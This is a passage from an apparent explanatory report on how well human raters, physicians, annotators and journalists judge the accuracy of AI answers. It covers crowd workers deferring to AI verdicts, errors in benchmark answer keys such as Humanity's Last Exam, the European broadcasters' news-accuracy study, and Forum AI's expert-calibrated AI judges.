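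Workers who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. Their overall score was 69.8%, which implies that they were right about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong. Seeing the verdict therefore raised their accuracy by about 15 points on sentences the AI got right and lowered it by about 16 on those it got wrong. At those rates, showing the verdict raises overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. Raters can thus score higher by deferring to a good AI, even though they catch fewer of its mistakes.

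Workers who saw the AI's verdict did worse than unaided workers on the sentences the AI had misjudged, even though the screen told them the verdict could be wrong. In a separate test, the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% right, but workers who saw the verdict still did significantly worse than unaided workers on those sentences.

Two experiments from 2026 extend these results to other tasks and newer models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected unaided answers from more than 420 people to 1,886 questions, ranging from factual searches to spotting deception. For the questions where the AI was least confident, they then showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone (37.7%). Most of the gain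 came from questions the AI had got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On those it had got wrong, the rise was 5.3 points, which could be chance.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge 3,957 items in groups of three, with and without help. When people could see three candidate answers from a model, group accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on items that the comparison model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. An employer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the loss of nearly half the useful corrections.

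Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid which one the model preferred, to discourage people from deferring to it. But on one set of deception tasks, when the model's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. The model may have written a more convincing explanation for the candidate it preferred. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't prove the help caused the drop. On the factual questions, where accuracy fell by 26.3 points, the assistant also lacked access to search, which the comparison model had.

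Both of these 2026 experiments used crowd workers, and expertise might offer some protection. The evidence on experts is older and less direct. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to transcripts. Their labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Experts can evidently be drawn towards a model's answer, but topic labels have no external answer key, so we can't tell from the rise whether the labels got worse.

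The same limit applies to *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which found that AI suggestions influenced crowd workers on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Specialists might be more willing to reject the suggestions, according to the paper. The results were more encouraging in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), where students who received suggested labels agreed with each other more, were more accurate, and corrected many of the wrong suggestions.

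### What a one-off entry test would have caught

Two of these studies did test people before they started. Wen and colleagues had each recruit judge ten practice items, watched how they worked and read their reasons. They kept 35 of 45 recruits for the passages and 10 of 20 for the programs. This screening removed people who agreed with whatever the model argued, submitted verdicts that read like ChatGPT's, or wrote tests in the wrong format. For these two studies, the table above covers only the recruits who passed.

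Jain and colleagues required people to answer every question on a short quiz about the instructions correctly before continuing. Such a quiz shows that people understand the task, but not whether they will find the right source for a claim.

A short test is also a noisy measure. If the pass mark is seven out of ten, a rater who is right 60% of the time will pass on about 38% of attempts, and one who is right 80% of the time will fail on about 12%. A longer test would separate them better, but it would still measure performance only on the answers it contains. Wen's evaluators approved 41.0% of the original model's wrong answers and 65.1% of the trained model's. A test built from the original model's output would have made them look much better at judging the trained model than they were. This matters because companies replace their models every few months.

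If nine of the ten test answers are correct, a candidate who approves everything scores 90%. The test therefore needs plenty of wrong answers, some of them worded confidently, and a separate score for how many of those the candidate approves. It also has to show candidates the AI help they will have on the job, including cases where the AI is wrong, because someone who works carefully alone may still defer to an AI's verdict.

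Entry scores can also be too low. The DeepMind researchers returned to the same pool of workers after many had practiced on this and similar tasks. Individuals working unaided now got 82.7% of the sentences right, up from 75.1%. The quotations that had helped before no longer made a significant difference. Showing workers everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

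## Annotators and physicians behind factuality benchmarks

A mistake in a benchmark's reference answers affects the score of every model tested on it, whereas a rater who approves a wrong answer affects only one rating. Some benchmark teams therefore test their evaluators and publish the details, while others rely mainly on professional credentials.

### GAMUT's gold jobs, quiz and audits

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, describe how Meta built GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. GAMUT tests whether an answer is complete as well as correct. For example, someone looking at a plate of jollof rice might ask what the dish is and how to prepare it, and the rubric lists the ingredients and steps that a good answer should mention. The rubric writers therefore have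 to decide in advance which facts an answer must include, which is what Tallam's two reviewers disagreed about.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, drafted the questions and rubrics, and people then revised them. The question annotators began with written guidelines and worked examples, then had to score 95% on a set of gold jobs (tasks with known answers) before starting real work. Two annotators independently accepted, revised or discarded each question, and a third settled any disagreement. The team also audited 10% of completed jobs and accepted or rejected them with feedback.

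Rubrics were harder. Chen and colleagues found that a general pool of annotators couldn't improve on the AI's drafts, so they gave the work to a small in-house team. Its members watched a video and took a quiz on the guidelines, with ten items that each paired a true-or-false question with a multiple-choice one. Those who scored 90% did practice examples and attended two 45-minute training sessions. Their questions in those sessions led the researchers to clarify the guidelines. They could also message the researchers while working. The researchers audited 10% of these jobs too, and sent them back with comments.

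The stricter checks thus applied to the less important judgments. The gold jobs and the independent double review tested whether a question sounded natural, required research and depended on the photograph. The rubrics determine what counts as a correct answer, but the people revising them had passed only a quiz about instructions. Chen and colleagues describe two rounds of human revision, with another AI pass in between, but no independent second reviewer and no adjudicator.

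About 94% of the rubrics' finished criteria cite a web source, so an outsider can check them without having to trust the annotators. For each claim, annotators opened the cited web pages, removed sources that didn't support it and added evidence that the AI had missed.

A 10% audit is better at catching careless annotators than occasional errors. If an annotator completes 100 jobs and gets one in 20 wrong, auditors will check about ten jobs, and there is only about a 40% chance that those ten include a mistake. The paper doesn't report how many jobs failed the audit.

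It also gives no agreement figures for the human annotators, only for three AI judges that applied the finished rubrics to answers from 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the models identically, with scores no more than 1.8 points apart. Qwen3-VL 235B, a smaller model, gave scores about 4 to 11 points higher but mostly kept the same order. All three judges used the same rubrics, so a false statement in a rubric would skew all three sets of scores.

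Such a statement could be costly, because GAMUT penalizes contradictions more than omissions. It sorts criteria into three groups by importance and calculates a score for each group:

score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

Suppose the most important group has six criteria and one of them is false. A model that meets the other five and says nothing about the sixth scores 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. A model that gets all six facts right scores only (5 − 2) ÷ (5 + 2), or 43%, because it contradicts the false criterion.

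Gemini 3.1 Pro also came first on the benchmark, with 58.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same score when Claude was the judge, so Gemini doesn't seem to have favored itself as a judge. But changing the judge can't show whether rubrics Gemini drafted favor the facts Gemini tends to mention. The annotators may have removed any such advantage, and a count of the criteria they added, deleted or changed would help show whether they did.

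### HealthBench's physicians

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench (2025), a test of how well AI models answer health questions. The physicians came from 26 specialties and had practiced in 60 countries. They helped define what to grade, wrote rubrics, and graded answers themselves so that OpenAI could compare an AI grader with them, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria (*Dissecting HealthBench*). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks whether an answer meets it.

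HealthBench's public data identify its physicians only by anonymous codes. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 grades from 186 of these physicians and had to infer each one's specialty from the cases he or she had graded. Readers must therefore rely on OpenAI's word that a grader is licensed or that a cardiologist graded the heart cases.

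Each grade records whether one answer met one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, so a pair agreed about 77.5% of the time. Physicians marked criteria as met in 77.0% of their grades, and two people grading at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is low for trained professionals applying written criteria.

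Strict and lenient graders were not the main cause of disagreement between physicians. Physician identity explained 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. An entry test that excluded strict or lenient graders would have changed very little.

Physicians who are equally lenient aren't necessarily equally accurate. Two of them can each mark 77% of criteria as met while one makes far more mistakes. Nobody can detect this from HealthBench's grades, because most disagreements are between two physicians, with no settled answer to show who was right. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from physicians who would grade the same case differently on another day.

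Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%, about the same as with no uncertainty. Clearer questions might therefore prevent some disputes. But these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

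OpenAI compared the AI grader with the physicians using macro F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. A grader that marked everything as met would match 77% of the physicians' grades but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation.

The AI grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* also reported. That isn't a demanding standard, because the kappa among the doctors was only about 0.36. The comparison also can't show whether GPT-4.1 makes the same mistakes as the doctors.

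### What a medical licence shows about grading

A medical licence is good evidence that someone knows medicine. Grading an AI answer also takes other skills, such as noticing an error in fluent prose, applying a criterion as written and knowing when to look something up. Medical exams weren't designed to test those skills on AI answers.

Doctors' agreement varies widely with what they are asked to grade, so a licence does not ensure reliable grading. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked clinical answers from five models as correct or not. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers on average, with a kappa of 0.61.

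*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) measured agreement between pairs of expert annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.76 when they judged whether a passage supported a statement, but only 0.51 when they judged whether a statement was factual. The paper suggests that differences in clinicians' knowledge and experience may affect factuality judgments. If so, an employer could get more consistent work from doctors by giving them the evidence and asking whether it supports the claim, though the verdicts would then depend on who chose the evidence.

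Agreement can also be very high. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* had two board-certified physicians review 197 items from a test based on HealthBench, after dropping five with conflicting rubrics. Their kappa was 0.90, and a third physician settled the remaining disagreements. HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader matched the final physician judgments on 95.9% of the items. This is much better than its original scores against physicians, but the two checks used different items and statistics, and only the later one had an adjudicator to remove individual lapses. We can't tell how much each difference contributed.

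None of these figures shows how accurate individual doctors are. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* offers some evidence. Eight clinicians sorted 30 written patient cases into three levels of heart risk under European guidelines, and the researchers compared them with an adjudicated answer key. Their kappas ranged from 0.15, barely better than chance, to 0.93, nearly perfect. (This version of kappa counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones.)

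The test had only thirty cases, and classifying patients isn't the same as grading AI answers. None of the clinicians confused the lowest risk level with the highest, but several AI models did. Still, an employer who hired one of the eight clinicians on credentials alone could have got the best or the worst. A short test with known answers would probably have distinguished the two.

As models improve, credentials may also become weaker evidence that someone can judge AI answers. In OpenAI's tests from September 2024, doctors could improve AI models' answers by editing them, according to The Decoder. By April 2025, answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 were scoring higher than physicians' answers. A doctor who could correct an older model's answers may not find a newer model's subtler mistakes. However, GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own, so its higher score than the doctors' deserves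 some caution.

### Checking physicians' rubrics against guidelines

Doctors' rubrics can also be compared with published medical guidelines. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without explaining why one mattered more than another, or formally linking them to medical evidence. This criticism helps promote the paper's own rival benchmark, which generates rubrics automatically from guidelines, but the criticism is easy to test.

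OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical workers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the company said that GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on the benchmark even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access.

*Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compares the new benchmark's 1,135 criteria with guidelines, setting aside 150 that concern formatting and other non-clinical matters. Guidelines support 881 (89%) of the remaining 985, do not address 67, and contradict 28. For the other nine, they describe the evidence as lacking or disputed.

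On this evidence, most of the criteria have a basis in medical guidelines, even if the rubrics don't cite them. An AI model made the comparisons, and the researchers inspected its work and put its error rate at 3% at most. Guidelines contradicted about the same share of criteria, so someone should read those 28 individually before calling them mistakes. A guideline can also be out of date. Support from a guideline shows that a criterion is medically sound, but not that it deserves the number of points it carries.

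### Wrong reference answers in finished benchmarks

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are incorrect, even though short factual questions should have the most reliable answer keys. It offers a replacement of 1,000 questions selected and modified from the original. The replacement was also meant to correct an unbalanced mix of questions, so the size of the cut doesn't give an error rate.

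Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, this makes little difference to models that score below 50%, as GPT-4o and Claude did when SimpleQA came out. But a model that got every fact right would score only 97%, and a model could score 99% only by repeating some of the key's mistakes.

Errors are better documented in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), or HLE, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which owns Outlier. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse used its agent Crow and independent experts, and found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 29% of the reference answers. The literature supported about half, and the remaining roughly 20%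 depended on interpretation, according to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*.

FutureHouse noticed the errors after testing its agent on these questions, so it had some interest in finding fault with the answer key. A paper that contradicts an answer can also be wrong. Some disputes are more about wording than facts. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a forum discussion of the audit, Metacelsus complains of trick questions and quotes one that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The reference answer is oganesson, an artificial element that exists for a fraction of a second and might not be a gas at room temperature.

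HLE's selection method helps explain why so many of its answer keys were wrong. Its organizers accepted a question only if leading AI models failed it. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key appears to fail, so questions with wrong keys pass this filter more easily. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models fail 20% of the others. The filter would accept nearly all of the 50 and 190 of the other 950, so the share of wrong keys would rise from 5% to about 21%.

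Careful human review could have removed errors afterwards, but HLE's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The HLE team responded with its own check and revised its paper by September 2025, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The team reported that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed, a rule the team considered close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how dissent was counted.

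It isn't clear whether an answer should be rejected when one expert objects or only when a majority do. Suppose three experts review each answer and each independently objects to 5% of the good ones by mistake. About 14% of good answers would then get at least one objection, but fewer than 1% would get two or more. Requiring a majority therefore avoids most of these mistakes, but on very specialized questions it may overrule the only reviewer who knows the subject.

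The largest re-check came from Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had outside experts judge each question, answer and explanation. AI models also tried each question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, and the internal experts chose between the proposals or combined them. Zhai and colleagues limited repairs to fields such as mathematics and physics, where people can check correctness objectively. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

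Some of the 1,143 revisions corrected an ambiguous question or a faulty explanation rather than a wrong answer. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up roughly a sixth to a third of the benchmark.

Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the original, and they treat this as evidence that their corrections work. That evidence is partly circular, because they identified suspicious questions by looking for disagreement between models and the key. The corrected key was therefore likely to agree with models more often whether or not every correction was right. The outside experts' judgments are stronger evidence, provided the experts made them before seeing the models'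 answers.

Errors were still turning up in September 2026. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from HLE and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The sample included only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate may not hold for all of HLE's physics questions. The errors were reported to the organizers.

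| Who checked HLE | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse's AI agent and independent experts | 321 chemistry and biology questions | Published research contradicted 29% of answers |
| HLE's authors, with expert reviewers | A health-focused subset | Experts disputed 18%, or 25% if one objection is enough |
| Zhai and colleagues, with outside experts and AI models | All 2,500 questions | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
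| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | 16 wrong or physically impossible answers |

The checks cover different subjects and define errors differently, so the benchmark's overall error rate is uncertain. But every estimate of wrong or disputed answers is far too high for a test that companies use to compare models whose scores differ by a few points.

### How often researchers report agreement

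Outsiders could audit these benchmarks because their questions and answers were available. Most papers that use human evaluators give readers much less to check. More than half of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read gave no figure for agreement between evaluators. Some had only one evaluator, but about half of the papers that reported using several also left it out.

A team can have a good reason to leave out its agreement figure. If evaluators discuss each item until they reach a consensus, their final agreement is not very informative. But a team whose evaluators agreed poorly also has a reason to omit the figure. About 35% of the papers reported at least moderate agreement, defined by Mei and colleagues as a kappa above 0.40, and only about one in ten reported lower agreement. Published figures may therefore make human evaluation look more reliable than it is.

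Claims of expertise are also hard to assess. Half of the papers that gave some information about their evaluators' backgrounds reported using domain experts, but Mei and colleagues accepted the papers' own descriptions. Another 31% used students, and 13% used the papers' authors, who often have a stake in the result.

The evaluations were often small. The typical paper used three evaluators and 170 items, and none of the 284 papers calculated in advance how many items it needed. With 170 items, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, even if the evaluators make no mistakes.

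Reporting may have improved. *LongEval* (2023), an earlier survey, found that only 12 of 44 papers that used people to evaluate long summaries reported agreement between annotators, although 33 had several people judge each summary. That is 27%, compared with the 46% that Mei and colleagues found, but the two surveys cover different kinds of papers, so the difference is only weak evidence of progress.

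Mei and colleagues published inconsistent figures for their own reliability. In their methods section, they report 81% agreement on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. In a sample paragraph meant as a model of good reporting for other researchers, they give 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same test. Readers can notice the difference only because the researchers published both sets of figures, and it is too small to affect the main findings.

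## The 271 journalists who graded AI assistants for European broadcasters

News organisations also publish figures on how accurate AI answers are. In one of the largest such studies, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters, working in 14 languages, graded answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC in 2025.

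Every broadcaster asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers took them from real audience searches and didn't design them to trick the assistants. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether they wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. They rated an inaccuracy a "significant issue" if it could materially mislead the reader, and "some issues" if not.

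The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants told broadcasters that he was still Pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Accuracy, apart from quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
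| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

The 45% is a poor measure of how often the assistants got facts wrong, because an answer with no link to a source counted as having a significant issue even if every sentence in it was true. Gemini did worst overall but had the fewest serious errors of general accuracy. If misquotations also count, all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), nevertheless put the 45% in its headline as the rate of misrepresentation.

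### How the broadcasters checked the grades

The organisers hid the assistants' names, so a journalist who disliked Gemini couldn't easily mark it down. Regular users might still have recognised some assistants, since Copilot gave the shortest answers. Hiding the names also couldn't prevent bias against AI in general, because all the answers came from AI. The organisers could have tested for that bias by mixing in some answers written by journalists and counting how often the evaluators found fault with them.

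Coordinators at each broadcaster briefed the journalists before they started. The central team supplied written and video instructions, definitions of each rating, and worked examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues for every question on the form. Journalists had to judge an answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that later developments wouldn't count against it. The methodology appendix mentions no entry test or gold questions.

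Afterwards, a project team at each broadcaster reviewed every significant issue to check that the journalist had given clear evidence and classified the issue correctly. If similar cases had received different ratings, the team compared them and, where necessary, consulted the journalist and the central team. After the broadcasters submitted their data, the central team reviewed it too. Most of the papers in Mei and colleagues' survey reported less checking than this.

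### Errors that nobody flagged

Reviewing flagged answers removes false alarms but can't reveal errors in answers that nobody rereads. Of the 2,709 answers, the journalists found a significant issue in about 1,219 and no significant issue in the other 1,490. If they had missed or underrated a significant issue in 10% of those 1,490, another 149 answers would count, raising the share with a significant issue from 45% to about 50%.

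Ten percent is plausible. Journalists found only minor issues in 36% of all answers, and underrating about one in seven of those would alone produce nearly the whole increase. The 45% could also be too high. If 10% of the flagged issues were false alarms that survived the review, they would cancel most of the missed ones and leave a true figure of about 46%.

The 20% figure for accuracy problems is more likely to be an underestimate than the 31% for sourcing, because a wrong date in a fluent paragraph is easier to overlook than a missing link. Software can find answers without links by searching for "http", and the project teams also checked that journalists had logged sourcing problems correctly.

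A second journalist could have regraded a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate what share had significant issues that the first journalist missed. If 15 out of 150 did, the estimate would be 10%, give or take about five percentage points. The appendix mentions no such sample, though the central team's final pass may have caught some missed errors.

### Strict and lenient newsrooms

The appendix also gives no figure for how closely the raters agreed, though the ratings left plenty of room for disagreement. For example, ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience". RTVE objected that its source had suggested he lacked "preparation", and called this "a very relevant nuance", but another editor might not have objected.

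The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets of grades. (The Finnish broadcaster Yle produced two sets, one in Finnish and one in Swedish.) The share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%. Each set had only about 118 answers, but if the true rate of significant issues were 45% everywhere, chance would typically produce a range of about 36% to 54%. Either the assistants did much worse for some broadcasters than for others, or some newsrooms graded more strictly. The EBU accepts that differences in interpretation probably contributed, and warns against using the study to compare countries.

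Broadcasters could have separated the two explanations by swapping answers. Fourteen of the 23 sets shared a language with at least one other. If BBC journalists had regraded some of the answers NPR collected in the United States, and NPR journalists some of the BBC's, any difference between their grades for the same answers would have come from the judges.

Checking individual journalists would be harder. They graded 3,062 answers, including 353 to optional local questions. If each answer had one evaluator, the average journalist graded about 11, too few to show whether that journalist was unusually strict or careless.

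### Comparisons over time

The BBC had run a smaller study of the same four assistants, with answers from December 2024. Its journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers then and in 37% of 237 answers in 2025. Sampling error alone gives that 14-point fall a margin of about eight points either way, so the fall is probably not just chance. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

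The test had also changed. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which may have hidden some of the progress. But the organisers had to choose the second round's core questions further in advance, so these covered fewer fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants. The BBC's journalists may also have become stricter or more lenient between rounds. Mixing some of the old answers in with the new ones would have shown whether they had.

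In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research "on a rolling basis", but it does not appear to have published another round. The closest thing to one is a repeat of the study by the Polish readership research organisation Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, which got similar results, as Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*. This makes it less likely that strict grading by a few newsrooms explains the original findings. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR instead judged answers with the help of fact-check documents from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

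### The broadcasters' stake in the result

The journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for audiences, and a high error rate helps their employers argue for the policies they want. The study's foreword says AI assistants may be diverting readers from trusted publishers, and asks for more control over how AI companies use news content. The EBU and its members were also pressing regulators to act. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 45% figure when it asked a United Nations forum on AI to recognise public broadcasters as a "trust anchor", according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

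There is still a good case for using these journalists. Many of the answers cited their own organisations' reporting, so they were well placed to check the answers against it. When Gemini cited a Radio France segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the evaluator at Radio France recognised the segment as satire. A BBC journalist noticed that ChatGPT said police had reopened a murder investigation only after a man was exonerated, when they had reopened it during his appeal. The journalists could also choose "don't know", and did so on accuracy for only 41 of the 2,709 answers. It would be hard to find outside evaluators who know the news as well in Georgian, Lithuanian and 12 other languages.

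The conflict of interest would probably make journalists too quick to flag problems, and the review of flagged issues was best suited to catch that mistake. But the reviewers worked for the same broadcasters. Using outsiders only for the review would have kept the journalists' knowledge and given the final decision to people with less at stake. The broadcasters' stake also affected what they measured. One criterion was whether an assistant attributed to the broadcaster opinions it had not expressed, which matters more to a broadcaster's reputation than to most users.

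None of this means the journalists invented errors. The study includes many examples that put the assistant's words beside the source's, so readers can check them. The BBC also reported the improvement since its first round. But the examples can't show how strictly the journalists graded the other answers.

### Full Fact's reporters and their own fact checks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested AI assistants as part of its ordinary work. From February 2026, reporters about to publish a fact check wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. Full Fact assessed the answers, then asked again after publishing the article. In five months it found 39 major errors. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. The total is a count, not an error rate, and questions about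 false claims circulating online are harder than the broadcasters' everyday ones.

Full Fact chose the evaluators from its own staff and mentions no second assessor in its account of the trial. The International Fact-Checking Network certifies fact-checking organisations, but not their individual reporters. The main safeguard was the published fact check, which lets outsiders examine the evidence behind a verdict. The reporter had also already researched the claim, so a persuasive chatbot answer was less likely to sway the judgment.

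The second round of questions is weaker evidence of accuracy. Some chatbots corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's new article, which shows that they had found the article but doesn't independently confirm what it said. If the article had been wrong, they could have repeated its mistake and still passed.

OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's method, but they didn't dispute its verdicts in the replies Full Fact quotes. Full Fact had used the models through a developer interface, which may give different answers from the ordinary apps. OpenAI also objected that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the results. Many of the fact checks were presumably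 online by then, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before they appeared.

In October 2026 Full Fact published a more systematic test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Full Fact staff wrote benchmark answers to 22 questions, graded the chatbots' repeated answers against them, and published both the questions and the benchmarks. The test ran daily for ten weeks on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

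Many of these verdicts are easy to check. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini once answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the answer wrongly included that day's arrivals. Verdicts on balance or "civic responsibility", another of the five criteria, depend more on the judge. With only 22 questions, one bad benchmark answer would affect about 5% of the grades.

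### Forum AI's experts and its AI judges

Forum AI, a company co-founded in 2025 by the former CNN anchor and Meta executive Campbell Brown, used AI models as graders. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with 3,136 prompts and 12,542 responses. The AI judges found at least one factual error in about 30% of responses, from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Forum AI reported that 90% of answers to questions about the US midterm elections were flawed. That figure combines factual errors, political bias and poor sources, just as the broadcasters' 45% combines different problems. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

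Forum AI chose the experts whose judgment the AI was supposed to copy. They include former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy and the historian Niall Ferguson. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reported that some are paid, some hold equity in the company and others take part for the publicity. Those with equity gain if demand for Forum AI's evaluations grows.

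Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* presents the experts' fame as a safeguard. The company uses no anonymous raters, and argues that people who have spent decades building a reputation are hard to pressure or capture. This safeguard works best if the public can see who gave which verdict. When an AI judge grades 12,542 responses, no expert has to defend any particular grade. A distinguished political career also isn't much help in spotting a stock price that is a few dollars off, one of the errors Forum AI describes.

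According to Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, staff interviewed the experts about how they assess an answer, turned what they said into criteria, and had them apply the criteria to real responses. Staff revised the criteria until the experts' judgments were consistent, then adjusted the AI judges to match. The hardest cases go to the expert panel and the company's own leaders, so Forum AI helps settle disputes about its own grades.

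The AI judges eventually agreed with the expert consensus 86% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and it is probably too high for new questions if Forum AI measured it on the examples it had used to adjust the judges. If the experts and the AI each found errors in 30% of responses, they would agree on 58% by chance, and 86% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.67. That is respectable, but the judges' mistakes could still be as large as some of the results. If they wrongly flagged 9% of accurate responses, a chatbot that never made a factual error would get the same score as ChatGPT.

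The ranking is more reliable than the individual scores. If the judges had wrongly flagged many more than 9% of accurate responses from every chatbot, ChatGPT's score would have been higher, so false alarms can't explain most of Grok's 43% or Claude's 41% unless the judges made more of them with those chatbots. A chatbot that puts more facts into each answer has more chances to make at least one error or trigger a false alarm.

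Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked to review the underlying data in response to the study. Brown said that AI companies were "grading their own homework". Forum AI is independently owned, but it hopes its experts' judgments will help improve the companies' models, so the companies it grades are also potential customers. An outside panel could test Forum AI's AI judges by grading a random sample of the responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, including those in which the judges had found nothing wrong.

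## Community Notes, where an algorithm weighs uncertified raters

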